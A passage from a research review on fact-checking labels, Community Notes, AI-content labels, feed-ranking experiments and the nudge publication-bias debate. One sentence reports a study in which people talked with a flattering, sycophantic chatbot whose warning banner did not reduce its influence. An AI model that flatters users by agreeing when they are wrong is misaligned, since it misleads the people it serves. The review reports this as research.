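NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, offers a browser extension that puts a coloured symbol beside links in search results and social media feeds. These symbols are closer to true content labels than DuckDuckGo's panels are, because each rating appears next to the source it concerns.

Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested the extension in a randomized trial with 3,337 Americans, 968 of whom also shared their browsing records. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites. The ratings also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small improvements.

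Most people seldom visit unreliable sites, so warnings about those sites can change little on average. Aslett and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the heaviest readers of misinformation shifted toward better sources. If that result holds up, source ratings may help a small but important group, although its members may also be the least likely to install an extension that shows them without a researcher's encouragement.

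### Community Notes and the posts that carry them

X's Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, attaches written explanations to individual posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's, and an algorithm displays only the notes that people with differing views rate as helpful. Meta has since introduced a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

The randomized evidence comes from Twitter itself. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), all Twitter employees, report that people who saw notes in a live test were significantly less likely to reshare the posts than people who did not. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction in likes and reposts at between 25% and 34%. That figure describes individual decisions, and the total effect on a post's spread could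 be quite different because users affect one another.

Slaughter and colleagues therefore studied whole posts. From March to June 2023, they tracked 40,078 posts for which somebody had proposed a note, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each post with a displayed note, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without one that had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its synthetic control after that point.

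| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The columns differ because notes arrive late. A 46.1% cut in later reposts reduced the total by only 11.6%, so about a quarter of the reposts (11.6 ÷ 46.1) were still to come when the note appeared. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites a finding that notes reduced reposts by about half if the notes appeared within 12 hours, but hardly at all after 47 hours. Most posts in Slaughter and colleagues' data never got a note, so the reduction in misleading content across the platform must be even smaller.

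This study was not randomized, and its estimates depend on how well the synthetic controls match. Slaughter and colleagues checked the method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and correctly found no effect in that hour. Other observational estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Still, the company's randomized test and the study of whole posts found effects in the same direction, and there is no comparable evidence that any other kind of label changes behaviour in a live feed.

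Nieman Lab's *Perfect moderation does not exist* (2022) describes a study of more than 1,200 of Donald Trump's tweets around the 2020 election, in which those with a warning label got 70% more retweets than those without. We can learn very little about the labels' effect from this figure, because Twitter chose which tweets to label, and the most inflammatory claims were probably the most likely both to be labeled and to spread.

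*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites research in which displaying a note on a post led users to write angrier and more disgusted replies. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the anger is directed at the claim or at its author.

### Effects on items without a label

If a platform labels some false stories, readers may assume it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect and demonstrated it in survey experiments in which people rated the accuracy of headlines. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) converts the results of the first experiment to a scale from 0 to 1. Warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, about a third as much. Both effects grew when the labels were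 more prominent. Adding a "Verified" label to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, presumably because readers stopped taking a missing warning as approval.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same thing with AI-generated images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts, half with real photographs and half with images made or altered by AI. A random two thirds saw three of the six AI images labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on the same scale, or 0.27 SD. Belief in images without a label rose by 0.019.

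Whether labels do more good than harm then depends on how many fakes they cover. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that only 33% of the deepfakes their experts identified carried a label from the platform. (They define deepfakes as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass for authentic.) Suppose that a platform labels a third of its fakes and that people see labelled and unlabelled ones equally often. The average change in belief in a fake is

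(share labelled × effect on labelled items) + (share unlabelled × effect on unlabelled items)

With Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates, this gives

0.33 × (−0.091) + 0.67 × 0.019 = −0.017

so labelling would still reduce belief in fakes overall. With the headline estimates, the same coverage gives −0.003, which is close to nothing. Labels would do net harm if they covered less than about 17% of fakes on the first set of numbers, or 26% on the second.

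This calculation probably makes the labels look slightly worse than they are. In the German experiment, belief rose more for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not significant), and greater confidence that real photographs are real is a benefit. The study was too small to establish that difference. Neither experiment took place in a live feed, where labels are rarer and people pay less attention to them, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown.

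### Effects on the person who receives a correction

A correction might also teach the person who spread a falsehood to be more careful. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, tested this with 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of eleven false political stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had already debunked. One story claimed that Ukraine was the largest national donor to the Clinton Foundation. The researchers ran automated accounts that looked like ordinary users, each at least three months old with at least 1,000 followers. They replied publicly and politely to the false tweets, expressing doubt about the story and linking to the Snopes article.

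In the 24 hours after being corrected, people retweeted worse material. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that the accuracy of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%, the partisan lean of their retweets rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language rose by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not detectably change.

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the explanation is attention. People spend some time composing a tweet but retweet almost without thinking, so a distraction should affect retweets more. A public correction may shift attention from accuracy to embarrassment or other social concerns, whereas a private prompt to think about accuracy has no audience. Partisan anger is a less likely cause, because the effect was slightly larger when the correction came from an account that appeared to support the corrected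 user's party. The researchers did not observe what people were thinking about, though, so the evidence is indirect.

The changes were small and were measured over only a day. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a Community Note appeared on one of their posts. The study was not randomized. The researchers compared changes in posting after a note appeared with changes around similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

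Chuai and colleagues found that after users received a first note, their number of original posts changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. The number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT language model, did not fall detectably either. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites earlier work in which people posted less after receiving a note, but Chuai and colleagues' interval suggests that any average reduction was probably small.

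The results were worse for the quarter of accounts with the largest number of misleading posts beforehand. They published 10.2% more original posts after the note, with an interval from 3.6% to 17.2%, and the difference from other accounts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Their number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but that increase was not significant after the correction. The proportion of their posts that were misleading stayed about the same, so these accounts seem to have posted more overall rather than become less truthful.

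This may not be a backfire. A burst of attention could both make X's volunteers more likely to agree on a note and encourage the post's author to post more, and the statistical adjustments may not fully remove this effect. The study also excludes accounts that had disappeared before the researchers collected their data. Still, the study provides no evidence that notes reform the people who post the most misinformation.

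Authors don't seem to lose followers after receiving a note either. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no loss, and the review of Birdwatch and Community Notes cites evidence that small accounts often gain some. Authors who keep or gain followers have little practical reason to change.

### Labels on AI-generated content

An AI label indicates how an item was made, which may have no bearing on whether it is true. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, except individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. Systems that were already on the market have a grace period before they must add machine-readable marks to their output.

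Survey experiments suggest that labels on AI content affect how people judge it more than they affect its influence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an AI label on an article with a representative sample of British adults. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers randomly told them that an AI model or a human expert had written it, or told them nothing about its author, and the message was about equally persuasive in each case. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them when they were wrong. The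 warning changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

People say they would engage less with labelled content. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two online experiments with almost 700 participants. When a label attributed a post entirely to AI, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower for emotional posts and about 27 points lower for informative ones. But participants in these experiments noticed the labels. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, cites figures from Meta suggesting that only about 0.006% of its users engaged with AI labels at all.

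In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues studied real behaviour by randomly dividing 152,634 shoppers on a car-sales website in Asia into seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw summaries that listed either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths. Each type of summary appeared under the heading "AI-Generated", under the heading "Human Editor-Generated" or without attribution.

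When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointment requests from 2.51% to 2.97%. It also reduced purchases. The table shows the number of purchases in each group of about 22,000 shoppers.

| Content of the summary | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | 70 | 97 | 38 |
| Strengths only | 85 | 110 | 87 |

The fall from 70 purchases to 38 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of 32 is about three times its standard error, which for small counts is roughly the square root of their sum, or √(70 + 38) = 10.4. But the study made ten such comparisons across two outcomes, and with so few purchases the size of the effect is very uncertain. When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label made almost no difference to purchases.

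Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously because they thought an AI system had processed many reviews. The strengths persuaded them to make an appointment, but the weaknesses mattered more when they had to commit an average of $62,000. The researchers call this a backfire because it may hurt the platform's sales. By the definitions used here it is a side effect, since disclosure rules are meant to inform people rather than increase sales. It may not even be a harm, if the weaknesses were real and the shoppers who held back were right to do so.

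The other recent field evidence is not randomized. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that after Kickstarter made creators disclose their use of AI, projects that used it raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated videos on a large video platform lost plays and likes after a disclosure policy began, but labeled ones did better than unlabeled ones. They suggest that openness reduced distrust, though creators who disclose may also make better videos.

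If disclosing AI use reduces creators' income or the attention they get, many will avoid it where they can, and platforms will have to detect AI content themselves, which they do not yet do well. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files that still carried standard marks of their origin, the four platforms they tested labelled only 61% of them.

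## Which feed redesigns have helped, and at what cost?

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram mostly sorted or removed posts by date or source, regardless of how hostile each post was. Later experiments have used AI models' ratings of each post's text to decide where to place it. Some of these redesigns made people less hostile to the other party by about one or two points on a 100-point scale. The drawbacks have included less rewarding feeds, less time on some platforms and, in one experiment, more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

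### The five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

For the largest of these experiments, Stray and colleagues held a competition in which other researchers proposed rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. They chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested the rankings on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit.

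The researchers altered the feeds without the platforms' involvement. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top items in their feeds and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The control group's feeds passed through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged.

Two of the rankings only reordered items. One, called Uprank Bridging, raised posts and comments that might help people talk across political divides. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scored each item for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranking used the average. The other, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostility:

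score = bridging qualities − (½ × divisive rhetoric) − (½ × toxicity)

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. Toxicity includes insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a calm post scores 0.50 for bridging qualities, 0.10 for divisive rhetoric and 0.04 for toxicity, while an angry but well-argued post scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Uprank Bridging puts the angry post first because its bridging score is higher. If half of each post's divisiveness and toxicity scores is subtracted, the calm post ranks first, with 0.43 to the angry post's 0.20.

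These two rankings moved an average item by about 15 places in a list of 50. The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped that score when they found it mostly measured comment length.

The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that an AI model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. The researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions. Meta once used a similar signal to rank comments, according to a leaked document.
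- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradicted expectations about each side. One example the researchers gave their AI model was a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to topics the user had recently seen. These stories made up no more than 15% of a user's daily posts.

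### Lower hostility, worse experiences

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on a measure that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of roughly 40, a drop equal to about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth. The thermometer result was significant only at the 10% level.

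The gap narrowed partly because people became cooler toward their own party. Estimated warmth toward the other side rose by 0.025 SD and warmth toward their own side fell by 0.028 SD, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. If the goal is for opponents to like each other more, only about half of the improvement counts. Participants did become more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

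The table shows each ranking's effects. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on Reddit | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
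| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three.

Reported experiences got worse by 0.038 SD overall. This measure was based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, surprising posts can be unpleasant, and posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. The team's account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization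 without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the rankings never went through the proper user testing a company would normally do.

Add News was designed to make people better informed, but it had no detectable benefit. Participants judged whether five recent headlines were true, and those who received extra news scored an estimated 0.089 SD lower than the control group. The 95% interval runs from −0.22 to +0.04, which excludes all but a very small improvement. However, the test was short, and the added stories may have been about events it did not cover.

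When the five rankings are pooled, knowledge did not change on average, but it fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats. That drop is one of two dozen subgroup comparisons and could easily be a false positive. It still deserves another test, because an intervention that reduces hostility but leaves one party less informed would be hard to defend.

### More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit

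Stray and colleagues report that the redesigned feeds reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) and Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). If X had already tuned its ranking to maximise time on the site, a ranking built for another purpose should have reduced that time. The team does not know why the platforms differed.

The headline figures for time probably do not describe all five rankings. They almost exactly match the published results for the two bridging rankings alone, and they differ from a simple average of all five, which would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The average for X is that low because Diverse Approval sharply reduced time there.

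The team's plan, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered as *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, listed total time across the three platforms as a main outcome. That time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with an interval from −0.40 to +0.03. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such feeds need not drive many users away, but it does not rule out a drop of nearly 5% in time spent, which would matter to a company that earns its money from advertising.

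### How strong is the evidence from the Challenge?

The researchers registered ten primary outcomes, and they did not adjust the published significance levels for that number. The p-value for polarization is about 0.024. If the rankings had no effect on anything and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be

1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ = 0.22

or more than one in five. The worsening of people's experiences has a p-value of about 0.0015, for which the same calculation gives 1.5%. The evidence for this cost is therefore stronger than the evidence for the main benefit.

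The polarization result is more credible than this calculation implies, for two reasons. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the outcome was not chosen afterwards. All five estimates also point in the same direction, although they share a control group, so an unlucky draw of control participants would have shifted them all together. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest effect the pooled comparison could reliably detect is 0.034 SD. A significant estimate smaller than that is more likely to be too large than too small.

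Many of the people who joined are missing from the analysis. The extension had 17,095 installations, but only 9,386 people kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final one. The early losses cannot have biased the comparison, because everyone kept their ordinary feed for at least the first 14 days. Later losses could have, but survey completion was similar in every group. It is uncertain how well the results apply to other people, because the researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and those who will keep an unfamiliar extension for months are probably unusual.

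The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Participants spent an average of about nine minutes a day on the three platforms on desktop, but just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For many of them, then, most of what they saw didn't change. The effects were probably smaller than they would be if the rankings also ran on phones. The time figures are also incomplete, since people who stopped using Facebook on their computers may have opened it on their phones.

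### Moving hostile posts down, and up, on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a more narrowly aimed change. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, took place during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign and involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. An AI model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

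The study lasted ten days, but feeds changed only during the last seven. In one experiment, the browser extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. In a parallel experiment with different people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Change | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party (0–100) | 95% interval |
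|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 points | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each result is only just significant on its own, but if neither change had any effect, the chance that both experiments would produce results this strong in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 3,000. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

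Adding an average of 11 hostile posts a day changed feelings about as much as demoting 85. A few heavy users accounted for many of the demoted posts (the median was 22), and the intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doubling the reduction in hostile posts would double the benefit.

People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension demoted hostile posts, and more when it added them. These emotional effects did not show up in the survey after the study. That survey took place the next day, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings toward the other party lasted.

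The 2024 manuscript reports no significant change in engagement. In the version published in *Science*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and suggest that this kind of research may be producing results that others can repeat. However, the measures differ somewhat, because the 2.1 points are a gain in warmth toward opponents, whereas the 1.5 points partly reflect cooler feelings toward one's own party.

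The comparison also doesn't show the benefit growing with time, even though the Challenge lasted for months. This is weak evidence, because Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent about 44 minutes a day with X on their screens, and those in the Challenge spent about three minutes.

### A feed that limits extreme users on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers there can rank posts without intercepting anything. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 partisan Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement and the second showed them chronologically. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post unusually often, made toxic posts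 less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

Engagement-based ranking showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. It also led them to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. The redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users also enjoyed Bluesky more.

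*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a summary of the study, reports that the new feed made people better at judging how acceptable others find toxic posts but did not significantly change partisan animosity. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.20 SD, several times larger than the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so they could easily have missed a benefit of 0.03 SD.

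In the same study, the most active 5% of participants produced 75% of all engagement with toxic posts. A formula that rewards engagement therefore gives them a lot of influence over what others see, which is a reason to limit those few accounts rather than change the whole feed. Bluesky's users lean left, though, and the pattern might differ on a network with a different mix of people.

### Hiding toxic posts altogether

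A platform can also hide hostile posts instead of moving them down. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Toxic here means rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave a discussion. The researchers asked 742 users to install the extension, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

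When the extension hid toxic posts from people's feeds, their own posts became less toxic, which suggests that the benefit could spread from one user to another. They also saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms, including roughly a tenth less on Facebook. Some moved to social media sites that the extension did not cover, so use of the covered platforms fell more than total social media use. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which may be why people stay for posts they would not say they enjoy.

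A later experiment found that removing toxic posts worsened mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 campaign and some outside it. After six weeks without toxic posts, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse than in the control group (p = 0.003). The share of people above the threshold for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

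To check whether hiding any content would have the same effect, the researchers hid a similar amount of randomly chosen, non-toxic content from another group, whose mental health did not change. People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also became lonelier, by 0.34 SD. The effect on symptoms was larger for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from big accounts. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised around topics rather than personal ties.

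Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that users often learn from hostile posts what their friends and political allies care about. Where a party was identifiable, most of the toxic political posts that the extension hid came from the user's own side. When a cousin disappears from the feed after a week of angry posts, the user avoids the anger but also loses contact with the cousin.

The explanation fits the pattern, but one study of this size is not enough to establish it. The study's standard error was 0.05 SD, so it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.14 SD. Its estimate is just above that limit and may be too large. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, found no change in well-being from the ranking that moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and its interval excludes a decline of more than about 0.05 SD. Both results could be right, either because its well-being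 questions covered good spirits and restful sleep rather than clinical symptoms, or because people cope better when an angry post from a friend is further down the page than when it is hidden.

### Changing what the feed optimises

All these redesigns add a judgement about content to an existing feed. A platform can instead change what its ranking formula maximises. Facebook did this in 2018, when it rebuilt its formula around "meaningful social interactions". The company wanted more exchanges between friends and family, but its software could only count reactions, and people also comment on and share posts that make them angry.

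In leaked documents, Facebook staff linked the change to misinformation and political attacks. The company has not published an experiment comparing the old and new formulas, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new weights contributed to either.

Another approach is to rank by what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility to the other party, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. It chose tweets by predicting what users would click on, but users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

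Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain. It had fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but it may also have favoured like-minded sources. This trade-off is plausible, since people who are asked what they want may reject an opponent's reasonable argument as well as an ally's insult. But showing people fewer like-minded posts for three months in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarization, so showing them somewhat more might not have much effect either. Milli and colleagues compared sets of posts rather than people who had used each feed, so their study can't show how much the trade-off matters.

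People's opinions of a feed can also be a misleading target. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a controlled online experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read three short posts and stated their beliefs again. Posts that had been popular with the reader's own political side left beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other selection did, but readers rated those posts as more insightful. Posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of increased agreement on some topics. Reading three posts in a survey is very different from using a feed every day, but the result shows why a platform that asks users only whether they liked what they read could miss the harm.

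### What distinguishes the changes that helped

The clearest difference from the 2020 experiments is that the successful rankings targeted hostility more directly. When researchers demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, they demoted those sources' holiday photos along with their insults, and the uncivil share of the feed fell by only about a tenth. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the posts they were concerned about. In the Challenge, rewarding constructive posts had a detectable effect on polarization only when the ranking also penalised hostile ones, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

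Adding news to feeds has also worked, without targeting hostility. Add News demoted nothing and reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, about as much as the best of the other rankings. Levy found a similar effect, 0.03 SD, when he invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. In both cases people saw material from established news organisations that their feeds would not otherwise have shown them.

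The platform may matter as much as the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues studied only X, where about a third of the posts their participants saw were political, compared with 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020. Among Challenge participants who had not used X before the rankings began, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 SD and not significant. A ranking that reduces hostility on X may do little on a feed that is mostly family news and recipes.

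The side effects depended more on what happened to the displaced posts. Reordering a feed did not detectably worsen people's experiences. Two of the three rankings that added posts from strangers did worsen them, but the third, Diverse Approval, which chose posts that both sides were expected to like, did not. Hiding posts had the most serious side effects, because users spent less time on the platforms and may have become lonelier. For a platform that wants to reduce hostility, the evidence so far favours moving hostile posts down rather than removing them, and testing the effect on users' well-being as well as their politics.

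## Do nudges that work in studies still work at scale?

Researchers have tested most feed redesigns only once, on volunteers, so nobody knows how well the redesigns would work if a platform adopted them. Nudges have a longer record. Governments have set up more than 200 "nudge units" to apply them in areas such as vaccination, unpaid fines and pension saving. Two large American units kept the results of every trial they ran. Their nudges worked on average, but the average effect was about a sixth of that reported in academic journals, and a few nudges changed behaviour in the wrong direction.

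### Government trials and published trials

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyses 126 randomized trials from the records of the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. The trials tested 241 nudges on 23.5 million people, and each had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. Most of the nudges were letters, emails or postcards that simplified instructions, reminded people of a deadline or told them what others do.

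For comparison, DellaVigna and Linos used 26 trials from academic journals, which tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people. They left out nudges that change a default, such as automatic pension enrolment, so their results don't apply to those.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect of a nudge (percentage points) | +8.7 | +1.4 |
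| Median effect (percentage points) | +4.1 | +0.5 |
| People in the median treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median smallest effect a nudge's test could reliably detect (percentage points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The nudge units' average effect is well above their median because a minority of trials had large effects. In DellaVigna and Linos's statistical model, 78% of the units' trials belong to a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the other 22% to a group averaging 5.1 points. An agency should therefore expect very little from a single new letter, but it may do well if it tries several and keeps the best. Even a 1.4-point gain can be worthwhile when rewording a letter costs almost nothing.

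### How selective publication enlarges effects

A trial with a disappointing result may never appear in a journal, because editors reject it or the researchers never write it up. DellaVigna and Linos looked for signs of this in the strongest result from each academic trial. That result was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold for statistical significance, in nine trials, but between 0.96 and 1.96 in only two. The nudge units' complete records show no such drop below the threshold. From the overall pattern of results, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials with no significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as the others.

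Small samples make the resulting bias worse. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, a test that can reliably detect 6.3 points has a standard error of 2.25 points, so an estimate is significant only if it reaches

1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points

Suppose a nudge with a true effect of 2 points is tested in many small trials. About 14% of them would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average 5.6 points. If journals published all of these and a tenth of the rest, the average published effect would be 4.0 points, twice the true one. In a typical nudge-unit trial, an estimate of only about 0.6 points is enough to be significant. Nearly every such trial of the same nudge would find a significant benefit, so selective publication would barely change the average published effect.

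DellaVigna and Linos used their estimate of selective publication to divide up the gap between the two averages:

1. The gap is 8.7 − 1.4 = 7.3 points.
2. Correcting for selective publication lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 3.9 points. This removes 4.8 points, or 66% of the gap.
3. The remaining 2.5 points, about a third of the gap, come from differences between the interventions, other causes or chance.

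Once the model included the characteristics of the nudges, selective publication accounted for 77% of the gap and the characteristics for about 20%. Academics delivered 28% of their nudges in person, compared with fewer than 1% for the nudge units. Academics also more often targeted environmental behaviour or redesigned the choice itself, and these kinds of nudge tended to have larger effects. Involving professors made no visible difference, since the federal trials that included them had an average effect of 1.0 points.

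These shares are rough. The 66% has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and the corrected academic average of 3.9 is not significantly different from the nudge units' 1.4. In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap. The nudge units also did not repeat the academics' 74 nudges, so a government cannot use the comparison to estimate how much a particular published effect would shrink.

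DellaVigna and Linos also simulated selective publication by the nudge units. If the units had published as selectively as academics, their average effect would have appeared to be 2.4 points, or 3.4 if they had also used samples as small as the academics' were. With small samples but no selective publication, the average would have stayed at 1.4.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications on nudging and reported an average benefit of 0.43 SD. They noted signs of selective publication but did not correct the average for it. Other researchers soon published corrections using the same data.

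Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other methods and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that low results were missing from the data, probably because nobody had published them.

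The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because their evidence was almost evenly balanced on whether the overall average effect was zero. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11 SD and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. In both analyses, they found strong evidence that the average effect was zero for nudges that provide information and for nudges about finance. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged.

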